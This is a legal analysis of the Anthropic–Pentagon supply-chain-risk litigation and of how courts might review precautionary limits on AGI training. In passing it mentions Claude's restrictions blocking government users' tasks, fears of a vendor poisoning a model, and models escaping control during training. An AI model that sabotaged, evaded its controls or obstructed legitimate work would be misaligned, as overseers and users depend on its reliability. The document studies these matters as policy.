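American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself selects a target and launches the strike.

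In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department (now called the Department of War), gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

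Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two statutes.

### Two similar statutes

Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive technology contracts. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, the head of an agency must make a written finding that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security" because it lowers the supply-chain risk. The agency head must also find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", a test much like the old duty to choose the least burdensome restriction on a chemical. An older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, sets the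 same two tests for the Pentagon's national security systems. But the two laws define the risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
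| Must the agency notify the supplier first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Which court heard the challenge? | The trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on 27 August | The government, on 25 September |

### The California ruling

The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The government did not dispute this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

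Lin found no good reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. That distrust came mainly from the company's open refusal and public criticism, and Lin did not see why a company that argued openly about contract terms would turn to covert sabotage. The government argued that courts must be "most deferential" to its predictions about supply-chain risk, much as the Supreme Court had been in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin answered that even with maximum deference, a court could not uphold a prediction that had no "articulable basis".

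She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder options. In his papers, he repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures but never named one. His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. One obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

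Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a new contract. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary and capricious. She decided to cancel it and permanently bar the government from enforcing it, while leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

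Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case, thinks the judge demanded too much. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

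Uncertainty about whether Claude would do what the military asked was central to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users wanted. The two sides had also disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

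Anthropic argued that section 4713 covers only hostile acts. The majority disagreed, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. It read two verbs in the statute's definition broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that this reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk.

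The majority also said courts owe "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security. The same three judges had taken a similar view in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

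On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Katsas reasoned, in a passage quoted by Reason, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only once the company refused a contract term. Lin had pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its campaigning, and that the threats began only after the dispute became public. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond afterwards, whereas Lin saw no urgency that could justify acting before hearing from the company.

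### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the free speech claim. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in May she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department".

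The wording gives each side some support. Section 4713 says "any person" and "manipulate" where section 3252 says "an adversary" and "subvert", so the majority could more easily include a company acting openly than Lin could. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

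### Did either court ask for a probability?

Lin wanted a concrete reason to think that sabotage might happen, and found none. She did not require a numerical probability. The D.C. Circuit majority did not mention a probability either when it summarised its reasons for finding ample support. It had less need of one because the event it was worried about, Claude refusing a government task, had already happened.

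| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What was the danger? | Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model | Claude might not do what the military needs |
| What did earlier refusals show? | Little: a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | That built-in restrictions can block government work |
| What did the dispute over the overseas operation show? | Little: an executive had asked about it, and Anthropic then confirmed that it did not object | That the Pentagon could not be sure of Claude |
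| Had the Pentagon considered milder options? | No, it only repeated the statutory phrase | The majority left Hegseth's finding in place |

At the May hearing, the government's lawyer had to explain why the Pentagon had not used a milder measure. She suggested that the main problem was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

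Lin's approach is closer to *State Farm* because she tested each step from the evidence to the conclusion. The majority's approach is easier to defend if the question is only whether a military customer can depend on a product. It is less convincing on whether the Pentagon also needed to exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work, when it could have just stopped buying Claude. The government told Lin that its ordinary powers did not deal adequately with subcontractors, but Michael's memo had not given that reason.

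### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

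In April, the government appealed against a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued in California in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against her August judgment. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under section 4713 but not under section 3252, and it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

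### Buying AI and regulating it

An AGI authority could cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling as an example of a court accepting an unmeasured risk from AI. Judges Katsas and Rao seemed ready to treat AI's unpredictability as a legitimate concern in itself. Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

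The ruling would still be weak support for a limit on training or release. The Pentagon was deciding what to buy, and a customer can normally refuse a product for many reasons that would not justify banning it. The dispute also arose during a war, when judges are especially reluctant to interfere with the military. And the Pentagon feared that Claude would do too little, whereas an AGI authority would mostly worry about a model being too capable.

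Lin's ruling suggests that, in general, opacity alone cannot justify restricting one AI company and not its rivals, because nobody fully understands how any leading model works. An authority could avoid this problem by applying the same limit to every model above a given level of capability. The authority would also be wise to finish its analysis before announcing a decision, since Lin treated the officials' hostile posts and the hurried memo as evidence that they had already made up their minds.

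### The June order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (Day, 2026) described the order as a White House ban on use by foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

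About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) saw the original order as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system for regulating AI.

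The order was much closer to what an AGI authority would do than the Pentagon dispute was, but no court appears to have reviewed it. The legal provision the government relied on is also unclear. Export controls on commercial technology are usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the government used that law, Anthropic could have challenged the order on constitutional grounds but could not have asked a court to apply the *State Farm* test to the government's reasons.

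## Would courts strike down a precautionary limit on AGI?

No court has reviewed a general limit on training AI systems, but the earlier cases suggest how judges would approach one. Suppose Congress creates an AGI authority, which then forbids companies from training a model above a set capability level until they show that their safeguards are adequate. A company can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so the rule requires tests at intervals during training. If the model reaches the set level, the company must stop training until the authority approves its safeguards.

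The rule costs $20 billion a year, as in the break-even example, and the authority has no reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. One of the companies sues.

Under any statute, the authority would have to pass the *State Farm* test. It would need to explain why it chose this capability level and not a higher one, and to answer serious objections, such as the claim that developers abroad would continue anyway. A careless authority could lose on these points alone. The wording of the statute would determine how much more it had to prove.

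### Limits that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate"

Congress used these words in OSHA's statute, so the company would start with the Benzene case. It would argue that the authority must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. It would also cite *Michigan* to argue that a regulator told to do what is "appropriate" must consider cost.

The authority could reply that Stevens drew his test partly from the word "safe" in OSHA's statute, and that the Eleventh Circuit refused to apply that test to railways. That reply would be weaker here than in the train-crew case, because Congress would have copied OSHA's wording decades after the courts had settled its meaning. When Congress reuses a phrase, judges usually assume it knows how courts have read it. The authority would therefore be wise to make a finding of significant risk.

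It could probably support one. Stevens's illustration of a significant risk was one death per 1,000 people. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts, of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity before 2100, convert to OSHA's 45-year working life as follows, assuming the same chance each year and exactly a tenth of people killed:

- AI experts: 7 percent chance in 45 years × one-tenth of people killed = 7 deaths per 1,000 people
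- superforecasters: 1.2 percent chance in 45 years × one-tenth of people killed = 1.2 deaths per 1,000 people

Both results are above one in 1,000, though the lower one would fall below it if the superforecasters' estimate were a fifth smaller. The company would object that the estimates are opinions about an event nobody has seen, whereas OSHA estimated the danger of silica from studies of sick workers. The authority's best answer is Justice Powell's opinion, which would let an agency rely on expert testimony where nobody can measure the risk.

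The authority would also have to show that its limit reduces the danger, and the forecasts don't help with that. It would need evidence that the safeguards it requires work, for example from experiments in which testers try to make a model break out of its controls.

A well-prepared authority would have slightly better than even odds of successfully defending a limit under this statute. Its chances would be good in the D.C. Circuit, which accepted very uncertain estimates for silica, and worse in the Fifth Circuit, which has twice rejected most of an EPA chemical ban.

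### Unreasonable risk and the least burdensome means

If Congress copied the old chemicals law instead, the company would rely on *Corrosion Proof Fittings* and list every milder measure the authority could have chosen, such as safety tests, incident reports, protection against theft and constant monitoring. The authority would have to work out what each measure costs and achieves, and show that an unreasonable risk remains even with all of them in place.

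This is much harder than showing that the rule is better than no rule. Like the earlier break-even example, the invented figures below assume a catastrophe that kills a million people and a value of $13 million per life.

| Measures | Total yearly cost | Total share of risk removed | Yearly chance of catastrophe at which the added step pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $1 billion | 4% | 0.2% |
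| The same, plus security and monitoring | $3 billion | 8% | 0.4% |
| All of these, plus the limit on training | $20 billion | 10% | 6.5% |

The limit on training adds $17 billion in cost and removes another 2 percent of the risk, so the calculation for that step is:

- $17 billion ÷ (1 million × $13 million × 0.02) = 6.5 percent a year

The whole package breaks even at about 1.5 percent a year when compared with no regulation. The Fifth Circuit rejected that kind of comparison when EPA made it in the asbestos case.

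The authority could argue that the milder measures fail against this danger. Testing a finished model comes too late if the model can escape during training, and security against thieves may not contain it. If the authority could prove this, the milder measures would remove much less of the risk than in the table, and the limit on training would compare better with them. The authority could add that its rule is milder than a ban, because a company can resume training once it shows adequate safeguards.

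A limit on AGI could also lead to dangerous substitutes. A company that can't train a larger model might run thousands of smaller ones together, and customers might turn to less careful developers abroad. The authority would have to respond if the company produced credible evidence that either outcome was likely and dangerous.

The rule would probably fail under this statute. Its chance of surviving seems to be about one in four, and lower in the Fifth Circuit. Congress could improve the odds by sending every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, as it did for national rules under the Clean Air Act, but leaving out the words "least burdensome" would help more.

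### Reasonable grounds for concern

If Congress let the authority act on "reasonable grounds for concern" about a catastrophe, "despite scientific uncertainty", the company could no longer win by arguing that nobody knows the odds, since Congress would have accepted that uncertainty in advance. The closest existing wording is the Clean Air Act's "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", under which the D.C. Circuit let EPA act on greenhouse gases without naming a minimum level of risk.

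The company might instead attack the statute itself, arguing that Congress had given away its power to make law. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible" standard to follow, as Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation. Statutes rarely fail this test. In *Whitman*, for example, the Supreme Court unanimously held that "requisite to protect the public health" gave EPA enough guidance. Congress should still define the catastrophe, because "concern" alone could cover anything from extinction to lost jobs.

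The company's other arguments would be about the authority's reasoning. "Reasonable grounds" still requires evidence, and under *Ethyl* an agency can't act on hunches. The authority would need to connect its test results to the capability level it chose and admit what it doesn't know. It should also compare the rule's costs and benefits at least roughly, unless Congress has told it to ignore cost.

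An authority that did this would probably win, perhaps four times in five. The main uncertainty is that the agencies in the earlier cases could point to harm that had already happened, such as lead poisoning or a financial crisis. A judge might decide that concern about an unprecedented disaster is reasonable only if smaller accidents have already given evidence of the risk. The authority could then cite what Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, calls the "rogue AI incidents" of summer 2026.

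Even a lawful rule could fail in practice if a court suspended it during the lawsuit. A company could finish its training run before the case ended, and a later ruling for the authority would not undo the training. In *Ohio*, the Supreme Court treated the harms on both sides as serious and based its decision on which side was likely to win. The authority would therefore have to persuade judges early that its case was strong, and explain why a suspension could do permanent damage. Congress could help by setting a short deadline for the court's decision.

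### Why a licence is easier to defend than a ban

A ban and a licensing scheme can stop the same training run, but they differ in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An agency defending a ban has to justify it. Under a licensing statute, the applicant has to show that it meets the standard, and if it can't, the agency may refuse the license.

A manufacturer must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. Mark and Scher suggest the FDA, aircraft certification and nuclear plant licensing as models for AI. Nuclear companies have traditionally needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it, and an AGI authority could likewise approve training and release separately.

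Suppose expert estimates of the chance that a new model will escape control range from almost nothing to 5 percent, and nobody can narrow that range. An authority that had to prove a significant risk might be unable to do so. A developer that had to prove the chance was below 0.1 percent would also fail on this evidence.

Congress has to decide where this burden falls. If the statute itself forbids training above a certain level without a licence, a company can sue over the refusal of its application but can't challenge the requirement as an unsupported agency rule. In the hypothetical, the authority created the requirement, so it must justify that requirement before it can demand proof from applicants. Agencies can justify such a requirement under a broad statute. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, upheld the train-crew rule, which puts the burden on the largest railroads.

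A licensing scheme also becomes a ban if nobody can meet its standard. If researchers don't know how to prove that a very capable model is safe, a company could fairly ask what evidence would satisfy the authority. The rule should therefore describe that evidence, such as a record of the safeguards withstanding attempts to defeat them, and apply the same standard to every developer. Mark and Scher expect few problems with due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment, but advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. They also expect a licensing scheme to survive a free-speech challenge if its standards are clear, decisions are prompt and applicants can go to court.

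### What if Congress passes no new law?

A president who didn't want to wait for Congress might try to impose the same limit under an older statute. The company would then invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and in 2015 EPA decided that the best system included replacing some coal power with gas, wind and solar. Although that could have been a natural reading of "system", the Supreme Court demanded "clear congressional authorization" because the plan would have reshaped the country's energy supply, and it found none.

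The Court had used similar reasoning that January, when it suspended an OSHA rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million people. The majority thought a 1970 law on workplace hazards did not plainly allow such a broad public health measure. An agency that relied on an old safety law to stop AI training would have much the same problem, however good its evidence.

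The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one statute a president might use. President Biden relied on it for part of his 2023 executive order on AI, which nobody had challenged in court by the time President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, so it is a poor basis for restricting what companies make. Their argument is persuasive against using the Act to limit training, but less so against using it to make companies report information, which the Act mentions directly.

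The government could also try to limit AGI through export controls. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 a "de facto licensing regime". He thinks the order's legal basis may be questionable because Congress did not design export controls for advanced AI. The government would have a stronger argument for controlling foreign access to a model than for stopping an American company from training one for American customers.

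A training limit based on an old, general statute would therefore probably fail, however strong the evidence of danger. A new AI statute would largely solve the problem if it clearly empowered the authority to regulate training. Mark and Scher note that Congress wouldn't have to spell out each policy. But a general instruction to "set AI safety standards" might not be enough, because a judge could read it as covering only tests and paperwork.

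### What the current proposals would ask a court to decide

Lawmakers and companies have proposed several standards for dangerous AI. They differ in how large a harm must be to qualify, and even more in what the government would have to prove.

| Proposal | When could the government stop a model? | What would a court mainly decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | After a listed violation, including a finding of "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Whether the violation happened |
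| Draft bill that Anthropic circulated | When the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of a defined harm | Whether the risk exists |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | The draft gives no clear answer | Whether the developer met its reporting and audit duties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | When the developer has not taken part in federal testing | Whether the developer took part |

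Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to assess their models for catastrophic risks and hire an outside evaluator to check the results. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found that a model in use poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. Penalties could include fines and a ban on deploying further models.

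The phrase resembles the Benzene test, but a court would use it differently. Under one of the framework's options, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. A judge would then decide whether the evaluator had found a significant risk, which is much easier to establish than whether the risk exists. But an agency with good evidence of danger could do little if a qualified evaluator disagreed. The framework covers only the deployment of models, so it would not support the hypothetical limit on training.

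Under another option, the agency would have to sue before imposing any penalty, though temporary measures would be allowed if a catastrophe was imminent. Court approval is central to the draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

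Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

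This test is much harder to meet than those in any of the three hypothetical statutes. Under *Baltimore Gas*, judges defer most to an agency's predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, and the draft would remove that deference. The word "imminent" would also exclude many catastrophic risks. A 1 percent chance of a billion deaths within five years might not count, while a likely attack that would injure 51 people next week would. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a greater harm can justify acting on a smaller probability, but the draft doesn't allow for this. A limit on training would almost certainly fail, because a model that doesn't exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk.

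There is a reasonable argument for involving a court early. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials can announce a decision first and write the reasons later, and a judge who hears the evidence in advance can prevent that. But Congress could require a quick hearing without also removing deference and requiring an imminent danger.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it. The promised changes were mainly to the part that overrides state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas that leaves out some of what the company eventually wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*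 and replies that the draft was too weak even as a starting point for negotiation.

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a harm can be foreseeable without being likely, so a court would probably not require a numerical probability.

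The definition matters less than the powers attached to it. Large developers would face outside audits every six months, and a federal centre in the Commerce Department would write the audit rules. Bullock points out that the centre could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but that the draft doesn't make clear what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate. The centre might try to fill that gap with its power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary to the administration" of the audit system. If it relied on that power to stop a training run, a court would probably hold that Congress had not clearly authorised it to do so.

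On 23 July Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that covers reports, audits and incident reporting. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The evaluation bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they take part and hand over the information the programme requires. The government could therefore win in court without proving that a model was dangerous. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully and still release a model that did badly.

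Congress has passed none of these proposals. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Is slow procedure the bigger danger?

Mark and Scher think courts would accept a well-written approval scheme, and that its largest obstacle would be the time rulemaking takes. Normally, OIRA can spend up to 90 days reviewing a major proposal. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and OIRA can take another 90 days to review the final version. A separate paperwork law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher put the total time for that approval at 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Their total apparently leaves out the final White House review.

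They expect AI to advance faster than this process, so the regulator would have to review its rules often. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of the process. Failing that, the regulator could use the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip public comment when waiting would be impractical or harmful. The D.C. Circuit accepted its use for a 2003 rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security threat, issued more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But courts read the exception narrowly, and a trial judge held that health officials had misused it when they required masks on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic.

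The earlier cases support their worry about delay and suggest their timetable is optimistic. The train-crew rule took about two years from its second proposal, the asbestos ban ten years, and the silica limit about two decades.

Letting an agency skip public comment has a drawback, however. Courts still review the rule under *State Farm*, and an agency that hurries has less time to find the objection that could defeat the rule. EPA lost the ozone case over one unanswered comment and the asbestos case partly because it changed its evidence after the hearings closed. It would be safer for Congress to write the first capability limit into the statute and let the authority adjust it quickly, with a full explanation and a comment period soon afterwards.

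A company could also challenge the agency's cost-benefit analysis, since assumptions about an unprecedented disaster are easy to attack. This would probably seldom lead a court to strike down a limit. About 30 percent of challenged rules fail in court, mostly because of other defects. Judges have usually accepted a disputed assumption if the agency gave a sensible reason for it. In *Investment Company Institute*, the D.C. Circuit didn't require any figure for the benefit of preventing a financial crisis.

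That reassurance was stronger before June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Ohio* and *Loper Bright* a day apart. *Loper Bright* matters less here because it left courts deferring to agencies' factual judgments. *Ohio* is more worrying because it let a court suspend a rule over a gap in the reasoning behind a cost calculation.

Agencies also lost over costs in *Michigan*, *Business Roundtable* and *MetLife*. These cases are well known partly because the agencies lost, so they make the risk of losing look greater than it is. The agencies had also refused to consider cost or failed to estimate it, which an AGI authority could avoid by publishing a range of estimates and a break-even calculation. Under a "least burdensome" statute, the authority might still lose, because it would have to repeat the analysis for every milder option.

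## Would courts let an authority relax AGI limits at will?

Suppose the limit on training survives its court challenge, and the next president appoints officials who want to repeal it. They would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* explains. Courts would then apply the same test to the repeal as they did to the limit. But officials can often weaken a rule without repealing it, and courts have much less control over that.

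### The airbag repeal

*State Farm* (1983), the source of the modern test, was a case about deregulation. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required car makers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. It expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under President Reagan, the department's highway safety agency cancelled the rule. The agency had assumed that about 60 percent of new cars would have airbags, but car makers now planned to use automatic belts in 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts. The agency concluded that it could no longer be sure people would wear the belts, and that the rule might not justify its cost of about $1 billion.

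Insurance companies sued and won. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A belt that fastens itself stays fastened unless someone detaches it, so it would protect forgetful drivers.

Justice White, writing for the Court, rejected the car makers' argument that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a decision never to regulate. An agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment about how to carry out the law, so it must explain the change. He also wrote that an agency may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty' as a justification for its actions". An AGI authority therefore couldn't lift its limit just by pointing out that nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe. It would have to explain why the available evidence favours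 lifting it.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices who disagreed with the majority about the seat belts, called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reconsidering a rule's costs and benefits. An election can explain why an agency reconsiders a rule, but the agency still needs reasons that concern the rule itself.

### When a change needs fuller reasons

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. The Federal Communications Commission had stopped tolerating isolated swear words on television, and broadcasters argued that it had to justify the change more fully than a new policy. Justice Scalia's majority opinion rejected any such general requirement. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy, give good reasons for the new policy and believe that the new policy is better. It does not have to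 convince a court that the new policy is better.

Scalia required a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. If the AGI authority had found that models above its limit might escape human control, later officials who denied this would have to explain what new evidence changed their minds, or why they read the old evidence differently. It would be easier for them to accept the finding and argue that faster medical research was worth the risk, because that is mainly a value judgment. Congress could rule out that argument by requiring the authority to put safety first.

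In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the department's decision to end DACA, which protected about 700,000 people from deportation and let them work. The department had ended the programme because the Attorney General considered it illegal. Chief Justice Roberts held that the department still had to consider people who had built careers and families relying on the programme, and whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. An AGI authority that decided its limit was unlawful would likewise have to consider narrowing the limit before abolishing it.

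In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), all nine justices accepted the *Fox* approach but found no improper change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let companies sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The companies complained that it had misled them about what scientific evidence they needed. Justice Alito answered that the FDA's earlier guidance had never committed it to accepting weaker evidence. An AGI authority with a vague standard, such as "adequate safeguards", could similarly approve weaker safeguards and deny that it had changed anything.

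### How often did deregulation fail?

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, tracked court challenges to agency actions in President Trump's first term, from 2017 to 2021. The government lost nearly 80 percent of roughly 250 cases, compared with the usual loss rate of about 30 percent.

The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to deregulate. The institute counted a case as a loss if a court ruled against the agency or if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued. Its tally included immigration policies, grant conditions and delays as well as repeals, but it could not count repeals that nobody challenged. The institute had also filed briefs against many of these policies.

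Many of the defeats were avoidable. *The Regulatory Loophole That Can Shut the Public Out*, from the government watchdog group POGO, blames agencies for misreading statutes, exceeding their powers and skipping public comment without a good excuse. An agency can often correct such mistakes and try again. The record therefore suggests that courts reject hasty deregulation, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a careful repeal.

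### Relaxing a limit without repealing it

The AGI authority could leave its rule in place and stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out executions with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts normally can't review a decision not to enforce, partly because an agency has limited staff and has to choose which violations to pursue.

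Under *Heckler*, a court may still review an agency's refusal to enforce if the statute tells the agency when to enforce, or perhaps if the agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". An AGI authority that announced it would ignore every violation might fall within the second exception, but one that quietly closed each investigation probably would not. Courts could review DACA because the government had not only declined to deport people but also set up a programme with benefits such as work permits.

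An authority may also be able to relax limits through waivers. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a source of toxic air pollution for two years at a time if the technology needed to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes President Trump as the first to use this power. In 2025 he exempted certain coal plants, chemical factories and other facilities.

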